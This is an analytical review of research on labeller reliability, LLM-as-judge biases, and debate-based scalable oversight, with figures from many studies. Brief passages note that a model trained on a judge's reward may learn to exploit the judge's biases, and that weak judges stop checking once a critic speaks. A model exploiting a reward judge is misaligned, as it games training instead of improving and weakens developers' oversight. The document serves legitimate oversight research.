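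Even labellers who do exactly what the developer asks make some errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write more and less assertive answers, and found that assertiveness skewed how often labellers perceived factual errors. A labeller who dutifully checks for errors can still be swayed by a confident tone. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes unreliable feedback to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases, among other factors. Stricter compliance with instructions would do little about knowledge gaps or cognitive biases.

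Developers' training methods often don't account for these differences. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, a 2026 conference paper by Huang, Zong and colleagues, standard methods give pairs of replies that divided the labellers the same weight in training as pairs on which everyone agreed.

### Labellers who hand the work to a model

A labeller can now save time by pasting the task into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated, using keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, the estimate was around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste,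 cut that share by about half. The share may well be lower for ordinary RLHF comparisons, because choosing between two replies is less tedious than writing a summary. It may be closer to these estimates for writing subquestions for amplification, which is more like summarising.

If the instructions call for the labeller's own judgement, pasting a language model's answers is an execution error, but the usual measures can miss it or even make the labeller look more reliable. A good model will pass most gold questions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than their human labellers did, so pasting may also raise agreement. A developer who dismissed the labellers who disagreed most with their colleagues could end up keeping the ones who paste.

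Pasting also weakens redundancy. Suppose a third of labellers paste answers from the same model, and the developer takes the majority answer from three labellers. On about 26% of questions, at least two of the three will have used the model, so its answer decides the result. In scalable oversight, that model might be a copy of the one being supervised, in which case the developer has no independent check on it. The developer also doesn't know who did the work, which is a problem whether or not a model could do the labeller's job properly.

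### What researchers reported in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Matt Putz and Rudolf Laine, two recent graduates, considered founding the kind of data company Barnes had proposed. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom needed human data, and tried to ask about past projects rather than whether the idea sounded good.

OpenAI's WebGPT project used people's demonstrations and comparisons of answers to train GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. One person from OpenAI estimated that about 60% of the team's effort went into collecting data. The team found it hard to get highly competent contractors for a consistent number of hours, and a small fraction of the workers often supplied most of the data. One researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task oneself.

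A researcher elsewhere wanted ratings on a scale such as 1 to 10, but often settled for comparisons because the team didn't trust its raters to score reliably. The researcher had recently spent a month screening raters, adjusting instructions and writing examples for quality control. The team had dropped many projects because it couldn't get good enough human feedback, and would have paid about three times as much for much better data.

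Even so, Putz and Laine decided against the company. No laboratory clearly indicated that human data was a key bottleneck it would go to great lengths to remove. Many researchers told them that a shortage of people with machine-learning skills held back progress on alignment. Most of Surge's customers were fairly satisfied, and one laboratory blamed most of the friction on people being slower and messier than code.

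The interviews support what Barnes says about researchers' time. They also count against a strong version of her claim, because by 2022 researchers could buy work that was good enough for their projects. But these were mostly RLHF or similar projects, which need less from labellers than amplification does. Researchers who had never tried amplification would have no reason to complain about labellers who couldn't do it.

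Several of the complaints also had little to do with instructions. One researcher wanted people to judge the quality of code, which was impractical because software engineers' time is expensive. Others wanted people who could make subtle judgements, such as how well constructed a study was. These researchers needed more skilled labellers, who reduce misconception and difficulty errors more than execution errors. One commenter thought the missing piece was software, and that debate and amplification would become competitive much sooner if researchers could easily set up systems that keep people working alongside a model.

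Choosing comparisons over scores may not have made the data much more reliable, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement with both, but comparisons make careless work easier to spot. In OpenAI's first summarisation project, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the team dropped ratings from 1 to 10 because they found it hard to judge labellers by them. Two good labellers could use the scale differently, and if most scores were 7 or 8, a labeller could get past the quality filter with a simple strategy.

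### Screening

Screening excludes people before they can mislabel data, but which errors it reduces depends on what the test measures. An attention check selects careful readers, a quiz on contract law selects people without certain misconceptions about it, and a long, difficult exercise selects people who can handle complexity.

In the drug and disease project, only 32 of 168 workers passed the entry quiz, and they averaged about 86% accuracy. These workers still disagreed with each other on the sentences that experts had disagreed on, so the strict quiz had not removed honest disagreement.

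*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contract labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI selected people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without screening them, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

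The unscreened group was thus more consistent, by a margin somewhat too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI was screening for sensitivity, and people who notice more potential harms may have more to disagree about, so this result doesn't mean the screening failed. But the best-known example of screening in RLHF provides no evidence that screening makes labellers more consistent. The two groups' preferences were still similar. Reward models that OpenAI trained on data from four fifths of its regular labellers predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data was used in training.

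### Tutorials that correct mistakes

*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that teaching people the instructions improves their work. Workers on Mechanical Turk read sentences that mentioned a person and a place, and marked whether each sentence gave the person's nationality or place of birth, residence or death. They had to mark only what the sentence stated directly. If it said a woman worked in a city, marking the city as her home was an error, even though she probably lived there. The task therefore tested whether people would follow a rule that conflicts with how they ordinarily read.

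The researchers called their method gated instruction, because workers had to pass each stage before going on to the next:

1. In a tutorial, workers read the definitions and labelled practice sentences. After each sentence they learned whether they were right and why, and they had to correct every mistake before continuing.
2. They then answered five gold questions, which the researchers had picked because people who misunderstand the rules tend to get them wrong. Anyone who failed most of these had to leave.
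3. The real work came in batches of 20, with five unmarked gold questions in the second, fourth and eighth batches. Workers had to keep at least 80% accuracy on their last ten gold questions.

Another team had collected labels for the same sentences in 2014. It put two gold questions in every set of 15, discarded the work of workers who failed too many, and took the majority vote of five workers. Liu and colleagues checked both sets of labels by hand on 200 sentences. Precision is the share of marked relations that were correct, and recall is the share of correct relations that workers marked.

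| | Gold questions and five votes | Gated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Half of the relations in the older labels were wrong, despite the five votes. Independent mistakes would seldom survive such a vote, so the workers had probably all misread in the same way, for instance by marking likely inferences as facts. The tutorial seems to have removed much of this shared execution error. Some of the improvement may instead have come from the training set, which Liu and colleagues built from sentences on which two gated workers agreed.

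The tutorial mattered because some poor workers pass gold questions by luck, and Liu and colleagues warn that many do when there is no tutorial. If the questions were yes-or-no, a worker who guessed blindly would get at least three out of five right half the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time. A worker who was right 70% of the time would pass the ten-question test 38% of the time.

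Training on the better labels also produced a better program for extracting such facts from text. The researchers added each set of 10,000 human labels to 700,000 examples that software had labelled automatically. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the program scored 0.40 with the automatic labels alone, 0.43 with the older human labels added, and 0.47 with the gated labels added instead. In a separate test, 20,000 gated labels raised the score from 0.40 to 0.60.

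In 2012, another team added 20,000 crowd labels to its own automatic ones, saw hardly any gain, and concluded that human feedback had little effect. Liu and colleagues checked those labels, which covered different sentences, and found a precision of 0.15. The teams used different programs and data, so poor labels may not be the whole explanation. Still, it looks very much as if careless labelling made a sound method appear useless, and the same could happen in a trial of amplification.

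A tutorial could correct labellers' misconceptions, such as the belief that earlier clauses in a contract outrank later ones, only if the developer knew that labellers held them and didn't share them.

### Contact with researchers

OpenAI's two summarisation projects show the effect of monitoring labellers more closely. In 2019, labellers picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article, while a model trained continuously on their choices. The model learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles straight from the original. Labellers nonetheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles.

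Labellers had instructions to penalise false statements but none about copying, and copied sentences are usually true. This explains some of the copying, but not why labellers preferred the copies to good human summaries. The researchers concluded that labellers had probably checked mainly whether a summary was copied, which is much quicker than checking whether it is accurate and covers the important points. Many labellers made this execution error, and the model trained on it.

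For quality control, Scale, the supplier, mixed in benchmark questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed, and removed workers who did badly on them. But if the trusted labellers had used the same shortcut, workers who used it would have done well on these questions. The benchmark questions also became recognisable as the model's writing changed during training. On Reddit posts, labellers agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%). This would be expected if they were applying a different standard, though the difference could be due to chance.

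For its next project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them before training. Researchers gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered their questions in a chat room, and kept measuring how often labellers agreed with the researchers. Labellers now compared two summaries at a time. The last two rows correct for chance the same way kappa does.

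| Judging summaries of Reddit posts | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Labeller with researcher | 38% | 77% |
| Researcher with researcher | 61% | 73% |
| Labeller with researcher, corrected | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Researcher with researcher, corrected | 0.48 | 0.46 |

After correction, researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, which suggests that the task had not become easier. Labellers' agreement with researchers roughly tripled, and they agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. Agreement could hardly go much higher while researchers differed on a quarter of comparisons. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the batches rather than the closer contact, because OpenAI made both changes together.

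Regular feedback of this kind mainly reduces execution errors, including the shared ones that voting can't remove, because researchers can see when all the labellers have started taking the same shortcut. It can also pass on the researchers' own misconceptions. It takes a lot of time, too. The training data required thousands of hours of labelling and a significant amount of researchers' time, and Barnes hoped a good supplier would take over that work. But if labellers improve because they talk to the people who designed the task, a supplier can save the researchers only some of that time.

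Labellers can help researchers as well. In OpenAI's later project on books, Wu and colleagues let labellers comment on the human-written summaries they were combining, so they could point out mistakes made at the level below. In amplification, such comments might help more than another vote.

### Clearer tasks

Labellers fail to follow some instructions because the instructions are badly written. The 2019 summarisation team found it hard to label consistently even when they did the work themselves, because each of the four summaries might have a different fault and nobody had said which fault was worst. They suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is most important can still confirm that each problem is real. This would also make careless labellers easier to catch. Reviewing critiques, one of the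 tasks Barnes had in mind, has the same advantage.

Yeh and colleagues recommend letting labellers say that both replies are bad. Without that option, a careful labeller with two equally harmful replies has to pick one arbitrarily, and the model learns from a preference the labeller didn't have.

Rewriting the instructions can make a large difference. *Re-TACRED* (2021) describes relabelling an entire dataset of relations between people, organisations and other things, using crowdworkers, clearer definitions and stricter quality control. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77, significantly higher than for the original labels, and three existing programs scored 14.3% better on average on the new version. Clearer definitions reduce both misreading and honest disagreement, so the higher kappa doesn't show how careless the original labellers were.

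### Redundancy and pay

Pooling many people's answers removes scattered mistakes, which experts also make. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017), crowdworkers' pooled answers about whether a sentence described a cause or a treatment were more accurate than labels from an expert or a single worker. Using more than ten workers per sentence brought no significant improvement.

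When labellers are already well trained, paying for extra votes may not be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues spent a fixed budget either on one gated label per sentence or on a majority vote of three, five or more gated labels per sentence for fewer sentences. A program trained on single labels did better, because the additional sentences helped more than the cleaner labels. This holds only for training data, and the developer may still need the extra votes in amplification, where errors accumulate.

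The evidence on pay is much weaker, because none of these projects varied pay alone. Paying per item rewards speed, which makes shortcuts such as checking only for copying more tempting. Hourly pay removes that incentive. Yet the gated workers earned only about three cents per question, including a bonus for finishing all ten batches. Higher pay could attract people who read more carefully and know more, and so reduce every kind of error. At least one OpenAI researcher whom Putz and Laine interviewed doubted that money was enough, because getting better data had also taken a lot of the team's own time.

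## When models do the labelling or check it

Barnes made her claim in 2022, when paid workers did most labelling. A language model can now mark the better of two replies at a fraction of the price, and it doesn't get bored partway through a long document. If models do the labelling, it may no longer matter whether people follow instructions.

A model can replace the labeller or check the labeller's work. In the first case, the developer writes down principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of each score, and the model applies them to each reply. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the second case, a person labels the replies, and the model reviews each label and flags likely mistakes for somebody to look at again.

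### How much of the work models do

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to the method use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, because even a small six-week contract for human data can cost around $500,000. But professional workforces still produce the datasets for the most popular models. Apart from giving preferences, people now mainly write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

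Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise say in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training still relies substantially on expert labels, model ratings or both where no automatic check exists, as in creative writing. They add that methods for fixing the faults of model ratings often bring back human experts to design rubrics and select data.

There is less public evidence about the second arrangement. Scale, one of the suppliers Barnes named in 2022, reports using it for problems that require a PhD, but that doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. The premise that models do much of the labelling is therefore plausible, but nobody has published figures showing how much.

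### Whether a model judge follows the rubric

The closest test of whether a model judge misreads its instructions comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They gave seven model judges a rubric in which 5 meant excellent, then the same rubric with the numbers reversed, so that 1 meant excellent. A judge that follows the rubric should change the number and keep the verdict. Models don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice for comparison. These are some of the results for summaries scored from 1 to 5:

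| Judge | Same score when asked again | Same verdict with the scale reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 90% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% |
| gpt-5.4 | 86% | 82% |

Reversing the scoring scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. A labeller who kept awarding 5 for excellence after the instructions had changed would be making an execution error, and the models seem to do something similar. The test is strict, because a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. Kim and colleagues didn't test people, who might well make the same error after years of five-star reviews. The remedy is at least easy for a model, which can score everything in both directions and average the results.

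Another test checks whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on each criterion. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which those scores explained between 10% and 74% of the variation in the verdict, depending on the model. The highest figure was for GPT-4o-mini, which also had the largest drop on three of the five benchmarks in the reversal test. A judge can evidently combine its criteria fairly consistently and still have trouble with the numbering, so passing one test of instruction-following doesn't mean it will pass another.

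*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric alone, without the reply under review, predicts a judge's output better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, since some criteria are easier to meet than others.

### Position, length and agreement

Model judges also have preferences that aren't in any rubric, such as for replies in a particular position. If every pair of replies is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge should pick the first reply half of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way and found that they differed from 50% by between 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 19.2 (Qwen 3 8B). *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that judges favoured the first reply on every criterion and in every language. When rating overall quality, they picked the first reply in both orders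 16.4% of the time and the second reply in both orders 5.4% of the time.

The evidence that judges favour longer replies is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges. But in *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, and length may matter mostly when the replies are otherwise similar, which a correlation over all comparisons could miss.

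A developer can detect position bias by swapping the order of the replies, and can discard verdicts that change. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were very consistent from run to run (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and still had position biases of more than 10 points. Some of the differences between human labellers' habits cancel out, but copies of one model share the same habits, so replacing a workforce with a single judge can turn scattered errors into systematic ones. If the judge also supplies the training reward, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of giving better replies.

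On MT-Bench, a set of expert preferences between chatbot replies, the 21 judges matched the human choice 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement on two equally common answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so much of the disagreement is probably about when two replies are equally good.

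On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. The better judges were mostly recent models, and developers have released stronger ones since the tests in March and April 2026, so judges will probably keep getting better at recognising correct answers. It is less clear whether they will agree more with people about preferences, where even the best judge had a kappa of only 0.51.

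### When the written standard runs out

Models that read the same rule carefully can still apply it differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied this with OpenAI's model specification, a long public document on how its models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as doing what the user asks and being honest with the user's employer. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole specification and had each model judge whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

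Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of these models agreed 67.5% to 76.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. The requests were deliberately awkward, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher.

The researchers concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not missed details or errors. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude rejected it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether an omission violates that requirement.

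Other cases are less clear. When a user asked how a bank assesses loans, o3 flagged the response for lacking the disclaimer required for financial advice. Claude passed the response, and its quoted reasoning doesn't mention the rule about regulated advice. Claude may have interpreted the rule differently, or it may have missed the rule, which would be an execution error in a labeller.

People and models can both disagree over how to grade an answer when the standard has gaps. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) examined one answer in a Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three models all noticed the same missing citation. One examiner graded the answer strictly, the other two placed it in the upper band, and the models placed it in the middle. The marking regulation didn't cover such an answer. More careful reading would not have produced agreement,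 because all six had already noticed the omission.

Experienced human raters often fill such gaps with unwritten conventions. They may know, for instance, that "good cohesion" in an essay means good for somebody still learning English. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that model judges all differed from human raters in the same direction where the meaning of a score seemed to depend on such conventions. The models may have applied the rubric literally. If so, they differed because the instructions were incomplete, not because they failed to follow them. The paper's data can't rule out other causes, such as a shared tendency to avoid top scores.

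### Debates with a model as judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models in place of human judges to test debate on a large scale. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued about questions from nine datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and four models of varying strength judged the arguments. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single consultant that was assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

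Debate compared less favourably with having the judge answer the question directly, without help. It helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

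In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models in debates without assigned sides. A proposer wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also argued alone. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The researchers could check every answer automatically.

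They measured success with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct. The open models' names include their size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Judge's own success at the task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, proposer alone | Judge checked, with critic |
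|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. If that also holds for people, a labeller may only need to read one objection and check it, which requires much shorter instructions than a full debate.

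In the last two rows, the judges often stopped checking once a critic had given its view, and treated that view as testimony. This looks a lot like a labeller deferring to whoever sounds expert. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from them. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, and five pairs are too few to show which one mattered.

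These experiments show that a judge able to solve only 13% of the puzzles can make good use of a critic's argument, provided that the critic knows more and the judge checks. They can't show how often people would check. gpt-oss-20B doesn't skip steps because it is tired or paid by the item, so its rate of checking can't be used to estimate a labeller's. Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

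Researchers could still run the experiment with hidden debate rounds cheaply on model judges first, but they would need human judges to find out how often such lapses occur.

### How faulty human labels distort the measurement of a judge

Before relying on a model judge, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong, and usually finds out by comparing its labels with human ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what happens when the human labels contain errors.

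Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 88% of its verdicts are correct. The developer doesn't know any of this. She has human labels for all 1,000 answers, from people who accept 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If she treats their labels as the truth, her measurements depend on whether the people and the judge make the same mistakes:

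| | True rate | Measured, if mistakes are independent | Measured, if mistakes overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts right answers | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Judge accepts wrong answers | 20% | 42% | 8% |
| Judge's verdicts are correct | 88% | 80% | 98% |

In the independent case, the people mark 260 answers as wrong, but 80 of those are right. The judge correctly accepts 72 of the 80, and each is counted as an error, so careless labellers make the judge look worse than it is. This also makes the developer's evaluation of the next model less accurate. If that model were right 60% of the time, the judge would accept 62% of its answers, but adjusting for the judge's error rates as measured against these labels would give an estimated accuracy of only 44%.

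In the overlapping case, the people reject the same 80 right answers as the judge, and the judge also accepts all 20 wrong answers that they accept. This makes the judge look nearly perfect. Shared misconceptions could easily produce this pattern. This case is the more dangerous of the two because the developer would trust a judge that accepts a fifth of all wrong answers.

If the developer knows the people's error rates, she can correct for independent mistakes. People marked 74% of the answers as right, so the true share is

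(0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80

For the judge, let *x* be the share of all answers that are right and accepted by the judge, and *y* the share that are wrong and accepted. People and judge both accept 65.2% of the answers, and the judge alone accepts another 10.8%. This gives two equations:

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.652

0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = 0.108

The solution is *x* = 0.72 and *y* = 0.04. Dividing by the shares of right and wrong answers, 0.80 and 0.20, gives the judge's true rates of 90% and 20%.

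The correction assumes that, among right answers and among wrong ones, the judge is no more or less likely to make a mistake when the human does. If their mistakes overlap completely, the same equations imply that the judge accepts 104% of right answers and −35% of wrong ones. The developer would notice that these figures are impossible, but a moderate overlap could give her figures that look reasonable and are wrong.

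She also has to find out how often the people make mistakes, which takes a set of answers that more reliable people have checked. If the people accept 10% of wrong answers, estimating that rate to within three percentage points would take about 380 answers known to be wrong. If only a fifth of answers are wrong, the more reliable people would have to check about 1,900 to find that many, which a small expert team could do. According to Choi and colleagues, a developer who has only one human label per answer and no information about how reliable the labellers are generally can't determine the model's true accuracy.

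Even with perfect human labels, using a model as a judge may not reduce the number of labels needed to measure another model's accuracy. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, using the answer key as the human labels. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than checking a random sample of answers directly in only 6 pairings, and in none on a second benchmark that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. This result is about measuring accuracy, so a developer who needs a million training labels may still save a great deal by using a judge.

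### Models that check people's labels

Scale's own account of model review is more favourable. Two experts each solve a problem without seeing the other's answer, discuss it if they disagree, and pass the result to a final human reviewer. Scale added a debate between models before the final review. Two models solve the problem independently. If they disagree with each other or with the experts' answer, they debate it and a third model decides. Scale reports that the final reviewer then flagged 1% of items, down from 9%.

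These figures come from a vendor's blog post about a service it sells, with no control group or outside check. Fewer flags could mean fewer errors, but final reviewers may also have become less suspicious of items the models had already approved, like the judges who stopped checking once a critic had spoken.

The check also produces false alarms. In Scale's tests on its own expert-level problems, debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But debate also flagged more of the right answers, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests. To illustrate roughly, suppose 90 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and debate flags 82% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones. It would catch 74 errors and miss 16, and would also flag 264 right answers. Somebody would then have to review all 338 flagged answers without assuming the flags were correct, and more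 than three quarters of those answers would be right. At least three people still handle every item in Scale's process.

Scale also offered its labellers suggestions as they worked. Only 15% engaged with the suggestions, and 87% of that group changed a wrong answer to a right one. These labellers may have been unusually conscientious, so the other 85% might not have benefited as much.

### Who still has to be reliable

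For simple comparisons and ratings, a developer no longer needs thousands of people who "actually read and follow the instructions". A good model judge can probably do most of that work as well as an ordinary labeller, if the developer swaps the order of replies and has a person settle doubtful cases. Amplification was always meant to hand the labeller's work to a model eventually.

Reliable people are still needed, but there are fewer of them and their jobs are harder. They write the rubric, settle the cases on which judges disagree, and produce the trusted labels used to measure how often a judge is wrong. These jobs require knowledge and judgement as well as reliability. Even a careful rubric writer may put a common misconception into the rubric if she shares it.

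A smaller group is easier to manage. Researchers can talk to twenty people every day, but hardly to two thousand, and daily contact seems to have helped in OpenAI's second summarisation project. But each person's mistakes matter more. One labeller in five hundred who misreads a criterion affects about 0.2% of the labels, while the judge will apply a rubric writer's mistake about that criterion to every reply.
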